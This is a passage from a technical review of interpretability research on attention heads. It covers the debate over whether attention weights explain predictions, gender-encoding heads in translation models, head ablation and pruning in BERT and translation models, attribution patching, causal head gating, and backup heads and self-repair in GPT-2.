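If attention shows importance, removing the words with the largest weights should change the prediction most. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it was only about 0.3. The correlation between attention and gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that handles each word separately. A recurrent network mixes information across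 words, so a large weight on the position of a word such as "waste" is partly a weight on its neighbours.

Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the learned ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 (clearly negative) with both. They found such alternatives for a large share of examples. The main exception was hospital records of diabetic patients, where a few words determine the prediction.

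Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and counted how often the classification changed. Removing the most-attended sentence of a document changed it more often than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed it. They then removed items one after another until the classification changed. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, removing items in order of gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention.

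Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but not their argument from alternative weights. Film reviews in Wiegreffe and Pinter's data average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same answer. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review, without showing that any model would learn them.

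Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's examples. They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new models' weights. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter. Some of the disputed datasets could not resolve the dispute because the model hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing all weights to be equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

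Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to be. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and one prediction can have several. A faithful explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, and agreed that, given their results, anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious. Only faithfulness is relevant to choosing which heads to study.

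*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tested models trained with equal attention weights. Accuracy in text classification fell by about half a point on average, while a translation score fell from 31.3 to 20.9. Shuffling the learned weights of the trained translation model reduced its score to under 2. Translation depends more on attention than classification does, so attention is a more promising guide there, although these results don't show that the largest weights are the important ones.

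Attention weights are harder to interpret in a transformer than in a model with one attention layer. In most of the 2019 models, everything the classifier received passed through a single set of weights, whereas in a transformer information can take many routes between two words. But a researcher who uses attention only to choose candidate heads can tolerate some mistakes, because removing those heads will show which choices were wrong.

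### From "she" to "la governante"

English "the housekeeper" has no grammatical gender, but an Italian translator must write "il governante" for a man or "la governante" for a woman. Often a pronoun later in the sentence shows which is correct. In one of Manna and colleagues' examples, a cook makes soup for "the housekeeper because she helped clean the room". When they tried it in July 2026, ChatGPT wrote "la governante" for both this sentence and the version with "he".

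Their test set has 1,582 such pairs, and the sentences in each pair differ only in the gender of the pronoun. They studied three open models adapted for translation: TowerInstruct, built on Meta's Llama 2, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, both built on Google's Gemma 2. In Italian, these models translated both sentences of a pair correctly 33, 43 and 64 percent of the time, respectively. When "they" replaced the pronoun, so the sentence didn't indicate gender, the models used the masculine in 76, 78 and 89 percent of cases.

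Manna and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention each gave the pronoun while the model was writing the article and the noun. They made separate rankings for "he" and "she", using only pairs that the model had translated correctly. They then zeroed the output of the top-ranked head, then of the top two, and so on up to the top 20. Each time, they measured the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, since the article is the first word that commits the translation to a gender. As a control, they zeroed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

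The table shows how often the model's preferred article changed to the wrong gender. The number of heads is where the effect began to level off.

| Model | Target language | Pairs | Heads zeroed | Wrong after "she" | Wrong after "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | Italian | 358 | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct | French | 398 | 5 of 1,024 | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| TowerInstruct | Spanish | 336 | 6 of 1,024 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
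| GemmaX2 | Italian | 403 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2 | French | 603 | 17 of 672 | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| GemmaX2 | Spanish | 521 | 17 of 672 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | Italian | 673 | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus | French | 765 | 16 of 672 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| TowerPlus | Spanish | 656 | 15 of 672 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Zeroing four heads out of a thousand, chosen by the ranking, made TowerInstruct write the wrong article for three quarters of the women in the Italian test. Zeroing random heads barely changed the probabilities, even when 20 were removed.

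Random heads are a fairly weak control, though, because they differ from the selected heads in layer and in many ways other than their attention to the pronoun. The ranking is also somewhat imprecise, because it averages attention over the article and the noun, while the effect is measured only at the article. A head that attends to the pronoun only while the model writes the noun can therefore rank high without being able to affect the result.

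### Why the feminine forms suffer

Manna and colleagues attribute this to the models writing the masculine by default. In their account, the selected heads correct the default when the sentence contains "she", so without those heads the model writes the masculine. A translation with "he" needs no correction, so it stays correct.

The sentences with "they" allow a rough check of this. If zeroing the heads removed all of the pronoun's influence, the model should behave as if the pronoun were "they". In Italian, TowerInstruct comes close to this for "she". It used the masculine in 76.3 percent of the "they" sentences, and zeroing the heads changed 74.3 percent of the "she" sentences to masculine. The match is worse for "he", where 23.7 percent should have become feminine and only 9.5 percent did. TowerPlus has the strongest masculine default (89.1 percent), but only 27.2 percent of its "she"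 sentences changed, so most of the pronoun's influence probably reaches the article some other way. The "they" figures cover professions that the model got wrong, so the two sets of sentences differ, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

The results for stereotyped professions give the explanation some support. In GemmaX2's Italian translations, 69.8 percent of the "she" sentences changed when the profession was stereotypically male, compared with 31.3 percent when it was stereotypically female, as one would expect if the default depends on the profession. In TowerPlus the difference was negligible.

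The published flip rates don't rule out another possible explanation. Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, including anything it writes regardless of the pronoun. For example, one hypothetical head might add 2 to the lead of "la" over "il" in every sentence, while another adds 2 after "she" and subtracts 2 after "he".

| Lead of "la" over "il", in logits | After "she" | After "he" |
|---|---|---|
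| All heads working | 1.5 | −3 |
| Without the head that always favours "la" | −0.5 | −5 |
| Without the head that follows the pronoun | −0.5 | −1 |

Removing either head turns the "she" sentence masculine and leaves the "he" sentence masculine. The two heads would therefore have the same flip rate, even though the first carries no information about the pronoun.

The real heads probably do not all push towards "la" regardless of the pronoun. They were selected for attending to the pronoun, and removing them made a few "he" sentences feminine, which losing a constant push towards "la" would not do. But a constant push could still account for part of the asymmetry. One way to check would be to replace each head's output with its average over equal numbers of "he" and "she" sentences, which would keep the constant part and remove only the difference. Another would be to measure how removing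 the heads changes the log odds of the two articles in the "he" sentences. The odds should move towards "la" if the heads follow the pronoun, and towards "il" if they always favour the feminine.

### Do these heads encode gender?

The paper, subtitled "Causal Evidence of Gender Encoding in Attention Heads", gives causal evidence that these heads matter for getting feminine forms right. It is less clear whether the heads encode gender information, as the subtitle claims.

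Manna and colleagues did not inspect the heads' weights, so their experiment does not show what the heads store. A head that only copied the gender from "she" would produce the same results.

It is more likely that the heads' outputs *contain* the gender, since the heads attend to a gendered word and feminine articles depend on them. But the experiment doesn't compare a head's output for "he" with its output for "she", and nobody trained a probe on the outputs. A head might instead help to determine whether the pronoun refers to the cook or the housekeeper, while other heads carry the gender. Measuring the same heads' attention while the model translates "the cook" could help test this. If they attend to "she" just as much there, they aren't helping to determine who "she" refers to.

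The best test of use would be to patch the selected heads' outputs from the "she" sentence into the "he" sentence. The minimal pairs are ideal for this because the two sentences differ in only one word. Without that test, the result supports the more modest claim that these heads are part of how the models use the pronoun.

### Two heads with the same effect and opposite attention

Manna and colleagues tested the heads that attend most to the pronoun. They did not look for important heads that attend little to it, and random controls are a poor way to find them. If a model has ten such heads among 672, a random draw of 20 has about a one in four chance of including any of them.

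Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, measured both attention and ablation effect for every head of Laya, a model that chooses among options rather than translating. Each option consists of a name and a description, and Laya computes its score from a marker token in front of it. Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. Their fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 58.8 percent of the time.

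They then replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average and measured how much this reduced the lead of the correctly named option over the correctly described one. The lead averaged 7.5 logits over 80 questions. They compared the reduction with how much attention the head gave from each marker to the name of that marker's option.

| Head | Attention from marker to name | Reduction in the name's lead (logits) |
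|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 3 | 71.8% | 3.81 |
| Layer 15, head 4 | 0.0% | 3.70 |
| Layer 0, head 5 | 0.0% | 2.62 |
| Layer 12, head 8 | 0.4% | 2.37 |
| Layer 13, head 4 | 51.3% | 2.18 |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 74.8% | at most 1.10 |

The first two heads have almost the same effect, though one gives most of its attention to the name and the other gives it none. The head that gives the name the most attention, in the last row, is not among the twenty with the largest effects. Sixteen of those twenty give the name at most 2.4 percent of their attention. Across all 448 heads, the rank correlation between attention and effect is 0.01.

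The two columns measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily rule out ranking heads by attention. The attention column covers only attention from the markers to the names, while the ablation removes a head's output at every position. A head with 0.0 percent in the table could still move information about the name between other tokens, or help a later head locate that information. Layer 15, head 4 is just before the layer where most of the name's influence reaches the markers, so it may well do something of this kind, though Khan and colleagues didn't trace what it does.

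Redundancy also hides the importance of heads that attend strongly. When Khan and colleagues blocked all heads in layers 14 to 17 from attending from the markers to the names, the share of answers that followed the name fell from 66.9 to 16.2 percent. Accuracy with the names in their proper places stayed at 90 percent. So this attention matters a great deal, but it is spread across many heads, and removing one leaves the others in place. Some heads also push the answer away from the name, and a correlation with signed effects makes them look unimportant even if their effects are large.

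The figures for single heads are not very precise, either. Each of the first two heads changed the share of answers that followed the name by 8.8 percentage points, or seven of the 80 questions, and Khan and colleagues consider effects of this size to be within the noise. The near-zero correlation is better supported, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.11. Across groups of four layers, attention correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking it, but there were only 13 groups and they overlapped.

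### When attention is a good first filter

These results are compatible because a group of heads can be important even when most of its members are individually replaceable and other important heads are missing from it. Manna and colleagues removed all the heads that attended most strongly to the cue at once and found a large effect, while Khan and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that attention did not predict which ones mattered.

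Kadem and Zheng describe two criteria from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) that separate these findings. Removing what an explanation marks as important should do substantial damage, and removing what it marks as unimportant should do little. Attention to the pronoun meets the first criterion for feminine forms. Attention to the name fails the second in Laya, and nobody has properly tested the second for gender.

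Attention seems most useful for ranking heads when a researcher knows which word carries the information and at which position the model needs it. Translating "the housekeeper" meets both conditions. The ranking finds heads that plausibly move information directly from that word to that position. It will miss heads that pass the information through an intermediate word and heads that process it after it arrives. It can also include heads that attend to the word but output almost nothing useful.

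Attention sometimes gives no reason to prefer one head over another. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a model under strong pressure to produce a word that its instructions forbid. The average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed to avoid it and 0.012 when it succeeded. That average covers all heads, so it could hide a difference in a few of them, as averaging did with Attention Tracker.

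The obvious next step for the gender study is to ablate all 672 or 1,024 heads one by one and count the influential heads that the attention ranking missed. This would not take a great deal of compute. Khan and colleagues ran all their experiments, including sweeps of every head in five versions of Laya, on a single consumer graphics card, although the translation models are about twenty times larger than Laya.

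## Removing heads from translation models and BERT

Two groups first measured the importance of attention heads in 2019, by removing heads from trained translation models and recording how much worse the translations got. These models have an older design, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. Encoder heads attend within the source sentence, decoder heads within the translation so far, and encoder-decoder heads from the translation to the source.

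### Switching off one head at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$:

$$\text{layer output} = \sum_h \xi_h \cdot \text{output}_h$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the model works as usual, and setting one of them to 0 removes that head. The experiments removed heads from an English-French translation model with 288 heads (16 in each of six layers, for each of three kinds of attention) and from BERT, which has 144. BERT had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models were not retrained after heads were removed.

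They measured translation quality by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of its 96 encoder heads changed the score significantly when removed, and four of those eight removals raised it. The most damaging removal lowered the score by 0.53 points. At the significance threshold they used (p < 0.01), about one of 96 tests would be significant by chance.

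Next, they removed all but the best head in a layer. This made little difference in most layers, and no significant difference in any layer of BERT. But in the last encoder-decoder layer of the translation model, it lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

### A score from gradients

Removing heads from many layers at once requires an order of removal, and trying every combination is impossible. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its error on an example) is to the mask:

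$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{output}_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{output}_h}\right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, so one forward and one backward pass per example are enough to score every head. The absolute value prevents positive and negative effects on different examples from cancelling. It also discards the sign, so a harmful head can rank as high as a useful one.

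Heads were removed in steps of 10 percent, starting with the lowest scores after normalisation within each layer. The translation model could lose 20 percent of its heads and BERT 40 percent, about 58 heads in each case, without a noticeable loss of performance. Removing more caused performance to drop sharply. This order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, perhaps because most of those effects were too small to distinguish from noise.

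Heads that can be removed one at a time with little effect cannot all be removed together. Removing any one of 88 encoder heads had no significant effect, but BLEU was around 30 when only a fifth of the encoder heads were left. Removing encoder-decoder heads did more harm, and removing over 60 percent of them ruined the translations.

### Relevance propagation and learned gates

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied smaller translation models, with 48 encoder heads, and used two methods. The first was layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the model's highest logit and divides it among the neurons that produced it, one layer at a time, working backwards. If a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input $u$ receives a share equal to its part of the sum:

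$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

A neuron that adds 3 and 1 passes three quarters of its relevance to the first input and one quarter to the second, so total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. A head's relevance is the sum of its neurons' relevance, normalised within its layer and averaged over all the words the model generates.

Propagation needs no gradients, but the shares become extreme when terms nearly cancel. If the terms are 3 and −2, for example, the shares are 300 and −200 percent. The rules also ignore nonlinear activation functions, and the scores can't be used to compare heads in different layers because of the normalisation.

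In every layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the others. Voita and colleagues looked at where these heads attend and identified three functions. Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 percent of the time. Syntactic heads find a grammatically related word clearly more often than a guess based on its usual position. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for such a guess. For finding a noun's adjective, the best head was barely better than guessing (74 percent compared with 72). The third function, attending to rare words, belonged to a single head in the first layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head picked out the rarest word in 66 percent of the sentences that contained a reasonably rare one.

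Their second method was to let training decide which heads to keep. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

The number of open gates has no usable gradient. During training, each gate was therefore drawn at random from a distribution that gives some probability to exactly 0 and to exactly 1, and the loss penalised the probability that the gate is not 0. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly all gates were fully open or fully closed.

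For English-Russian, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. When 17 heads remained, they still covered all three functions. With fewer heads, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax as well.

### How much of this is retraining?

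The two papers removed very different numbers of heads partly because Voita and colleagues let the encoder adapt. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that after enough fine-tuning, the remaining heads no longer correspond one-to-one to the original ones. We can then learn little about the original heads from the importance of the remaining ones.

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, tested this by removing heads at random and then fine-tuning. Their English-Russian model had 144 heads across all three kinds of attention, the same number as Voita's. The table compares the BLEU lost in the two papers when heads of all three kinds were pruned. The ranges for random removal include results from several ways of dividing the removed heads among layers and kinds of attention.

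| Heads kept, of 144 | Learned gates | Random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 75 | no loss | gain of 0.29 to loss of 0.13 |
| 57 or 58 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| 36 | 0.54 | 0.61 to 1.14 |
| 26 or 27 | 0.70 | 1.12 to 2.14 |

Until about 60 percent of the heads are removed, careful selection has no clear advantage over random selection. When a quarter of the heads or fewer remain, careful selection seems to help. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained separate models and each random result varies by about 0.2 BLEU.

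The spare heads seem useful during training. When Voita and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only 26 heads, it scored 28.41, compared with 28.90 for the model they had pruned to that size. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports that removing up to three quarters of the heads early in training lowered BLEU by only about 0.1, while removing them before training reduced quality.

### What a slope misses

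The gradient score measures how the loss changes when a head becomes *slightly* weaker. Removing the head is a much larger change, and the loss is rarely linear over that range. Suppose the model chooses between two words, so its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the right word's logit minus the other word's. Head A adds 10 to $m$ in one sentence, and head B adds 1 in another.

| | Head A | Head B |
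|---|---|---|
| Lead with the head | 8 | 0 |
| Lead without it | −2 | −1 |
| Rise in loss predicted from the slope | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Actual rise in loss | 2.13 | 0.62 |

B's slope is about 150 times as large as A's, although removing A does more than three times as much damage. With A in place, the model is so confident that weakening A a little hardly affects the loss. Averaging over many sentences reduces this problem, but a head that mostly supports confident predictions will still score too low.

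Researchers now use the same shortcut, called attribution patching, to estimate the results of activation patching. They multiply the gradient by the difference between a component's activations in two runs. Measuring a difference in logits avoids the problem with head A, because the logits don't level off as the loss does. But other parts of the network are nonlinear too. *AtP* (2024) finds that the estimate often misses important queries and keys when the attention softmax is saturated (nearly all the weight is already on one token). In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for the connections between components explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

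Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, express the error as a series. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output measure, then

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

They find that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, and that the curvature of the component itself is almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Adding the quadratic term corrects the estimate when the change is small. For head A, it would raise the predicted loss only from 0.003 to 0.020, because the remainder is not small there. For large changes, they therefore divide the path into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

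A remedy that needs less computation is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors this reveals to correct other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80 percent of the error, and the estimates for the same components were wrong on different prompts. For the attention heads of two Qwen models, corrections learned from a few prompts reduced the error in estimates of average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 percent.

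### Attention attribution

Following the whole path is also the idea behind an earlier score, from Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*. They scale all the attention weights $A$ in a layer from zero up to their actual values and add up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, in practice the probability of the correct answer, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Twenty steps approximate the integral well enough. For head A, averaging the slope over the full range of its mask would give the correct 2.13. In BERT, the separator token receives a lot of attention but little attribution, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that its vectors are short.

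A head's score is its largest single attribution, averaged over examples. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task Michel and colleagues also used, ranking heads by this score gave about 60 percent accuracy with only 10 percent of BERT's heads left, compared with about 40 percent for their gradient score and about a third for chance. On three other tasks, Hao and colleagues describe the two rankings only as competitive. The integral weakens every head in the layer together, so a head's score partly reflects how the others behave at reduced strength.

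Retraining matters more than either score. Budhraja and colleagues chose a tenth of BERT's heads at random, removed the rest, fine-tuned the model, and reached 75 percent on the same task.

### Causal Head Gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid this complication by learning gates while the model's own weights stay frozen. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales one head's output. But a gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous, since the head may be useful or the gate may simply have had no reason to close. So they fit the gates under opposite pressures, by minimising

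$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h}).$$

The first term is small when the model predicts the correct text $y$ well. The second term uses a clipped inverse sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}$, which increases with the gate $G_{l,h}$ of head $h$ in layer $l$. The first fit uses $\lambda = 0$, and two further fits start from its result. One uses a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 1 and gives the matrix $G^+$. The other uses a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them towards 0 and gives $G^-$.

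| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | worse performance |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | better performance |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | none |

For example, a head with gates of 0.95 and 0.10 has an irrelevance score of 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Unlike the 2019 gradient score, this method separates harmful heads from useful ones.

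Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. About 63 percent of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax problems and 65 percent to commonsense questions, but only 39 percent to mathematics, for which 53 percent were facilitating. When they switched heads off in order of each score, performance changed in the expected direction. Heads that earlier activation-patching methods had identified also tended to have high facilitation scores.

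The roles often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated each fit from ten random starting points. On the syntax problems, 68 to 73 percent of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, depending on the model, but no more than 1.5 percent were facilitating in all ten. For mathematics, 18 to 38 percent were facilitating in all ten. The model's weights never changed, so retraining cannot explain the variation. Nam and colleagues conclude that several largely separate sets of heads can each perform the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

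They also fitted gates to remove one ability and preserve another. A model can infer a task, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, from examples in the prompt or from a written instruction. They fitted gates on five other tasks to remove instruction following. On plurals, these gates reduced accuracy from 98 percent to zero with an instruction, but only to 92 percent with examples. Gates fitted to remove learning from examples were less selective, reducing accuracy to zero with examples but also to 21 percent with an instruction.

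In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) put learned gates to practical use. They fit the gates separately to a model's confident mistakes and its confident correct answers, then switch off typically six to eight heads for all inputs. This made the models' confidence match their accuracy better on five multiple-choice tests. They usually fit the gates on fewer than 50 examples, so given the instability that Nam and colleagues found, other sets of heads might work as well.

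### What removal says about content

A head may encode a lot of information even if the model works well without it. Suppose two heads each raise the score of "her" relative to "his" by 3, and nothing else affects the choice. If either head is removed, "her" still leads by 3 and the answer stays the same, although both heads' outputs contain the subject's gender. Other heads may also change their outputs after one is removed. Even a high relevance score doesn't rule out such redundancy. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) removed the six top-ranked heads from a classifier that detects prompt injection, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only about 0.01.

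A head can also be useless for one task and necessary for another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained BERT on five tasks at once and ranked its heads for each task by the gradient score. On one task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the intact model was right 90.3 percent of the time. Removing 30 percent of the heads at random reduced this to 85.1 percent. Removing the 30 percent most important for judging film reviews reduced it to 74.0 percent, and removing the 30 percent most important for the question task reduced it to 57.5 percent, not far above chance.

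The number of removable heads may reflect the task more than the heads themselves. In a model of attention simple enough to analyse mathematically, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that the number of removable heads is roughly the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data. A model with 20 heads and five such features could lose about 15 heads.

The performance measure can also hide a loss. Zeroing four heads made TowerInstruct write the wrong Italian article for most of the women in Manna and colleagues' test. If such sentences were a small part of an ordinary test set, BLEU would hardly fall, because each error changes only a word or two. A researcher who pruned by BLEU might then discard those heads as redundant.

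A large drop in performance after removing a head doesn't show what information the head carries. The clearest example in Michel and colleagues' results is the last encoder-decoder layer, where reducing the layer to one head hurt translation most. This layer brings information from the source sentence to the decoder just before the model chooses a word. The drop shows that the model depends on this information, but the information may be about the meaning of a source word, its grammar, or which word to translate next.

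The same is true of Voita's rare-word head. It has by far the highest relevance in its layer, and its attention pattern is easy to describe, but its output might encode the identity of the rare word or only the fact that the sentence contains one. Patching in the head's output from a sentence with a different, equally rare word would help distinguish these possibilities.

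## Removing heads from GPT-2: compensation, controls and errors of method

When researchers remove a head and a model's output barely changes, the head may have been useless, or other heads may have taken over its function. GPT-2 small is a good model for telling these cases apart because researchers understand some of its 144 heads unusually well. It is also small enough for an ordinary computer to test every head in a few minutes. An audit that did this in October 2026 found that the code for removing a head can itself contain errors.

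### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

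They traced this preference to 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry this information to the last position, where it lowers the attention that a third group, the name movers, gives to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. Two of the three main name movers are in layer 9 and the other is in layer 10.

To check that the name movers copy, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's output-value part and by the unembedding. In over 95 percent of cases, the name that went in was among the five tokens with the highest logits, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. So a name mover copies whatever name it attends to rather than storing the answer, and the earlier heads determine which name it attends to.

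To find out whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found all at once. This should have removed most of the model's preference for "Mary", but the lead fell by only 5 percent because other heads in the late layers now wrote the name instead. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of them attend and copy much as the name movers do, two attend to both names equally, and one favours the wrong name.

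*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured this change. Removing the three name movers reduced the lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backup heads' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Removing heads one at a time from the intact model is a poor way to find backup heads. When heads are scored this way, a random backup head outranks a random other head only 60 percent of the time. Gong and colleagues instead removed the name movers first, then measured how much more each remaining head mattered than before, which raised the figure to 94 percent. This result is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backup heads by removing the name movers first.

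In another, more convincing experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held their eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. This lowered the lead by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. The method requires knowing which heads to remove first, and for most tasks nobody has a map like the one for GPT-2 small.

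### Direct and total effects

The name movers matter a great deal by one measure and very little by another. Let $y$ be the logit of the right answer, $z$ a head's output, and $m$ the outputs of all the other components. A researcher replaces $z$ with $z'$, and the later components, if they are free to respond, change their outputs from $m$ to $m'$. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = y(z', m) - y(z, m), \qquad \text{total effect} = y(z', m') - y(z, m).$$

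Ordinary removal measures a head's total effect. To measure its direct effect, researchers hold everything else fixed or read off the head's contribution to the logit, as in the "Anna has lost" example. Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching, which holds the other heads fixed but lets later MLPs respond.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

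If a head has a large direct effect but no total effect, it may have a backup, or a later component may be cancelling its output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two toy circuits, one of each kind, that produce the same numbers. Suppose a head adds 3 to the lead of "her" over "his". In one model, a later MLP always subtracts whatever the head adds. In another, a later head adds 3 only when the earlier head hasn't. Removing the earlier head doesn't change the answer in either model, even though the head normally produces the answer in the model with the backup and never influences it in the model with the MLP. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare what the later components do before and after the removal.

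### Where the compensation comes from

McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of entire attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model and ran it on 1,209 factual prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model but lowered it less after the replacement.

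Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. It remains unclear why training would produce compensation for damage that doesn't occur when the model is in use.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They found self-repair for many late heads, but it was partial and varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the right answer's logit.

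Some of this requires no response from any head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the factor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds,

$$\text{total effect} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{direct effect}.$$

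If a logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent increase in scale offsets more than half of the drop. With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by about 0.23. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) separates the causes of compensation in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. After ten heads that retrieve information from the text were removed, compensation amounted to 0.97 logits. The paper attributes 0.51 of this to other heads and MLPs contributing more, and the rest to rescaling and to certain heads suppressing the answer less. In another model, it also finds compensation after the heads' weights are stored at very low precision, which is milder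 damage than removal.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues found that two heads in GPT-2 small, layer 10 head 7 and layer 11 head 10, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the correct name instead of raising it. Removing their direct contribution makes the model better at the task, so a study that used only this task would classify them as harmful.

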